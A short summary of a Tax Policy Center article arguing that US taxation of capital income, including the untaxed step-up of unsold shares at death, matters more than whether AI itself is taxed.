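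The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that how the United States taxes capital in general matters more than whether it taxes AI. The current system taxes only a fraction of capital income. For example, if a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion and the founder dies without selling them, nobody ever pays income tax on the $999 million gain. Congress could end this exemption without defining AI, but it would still collect no tax on the gains of an owner that never dies and never sells its shares.
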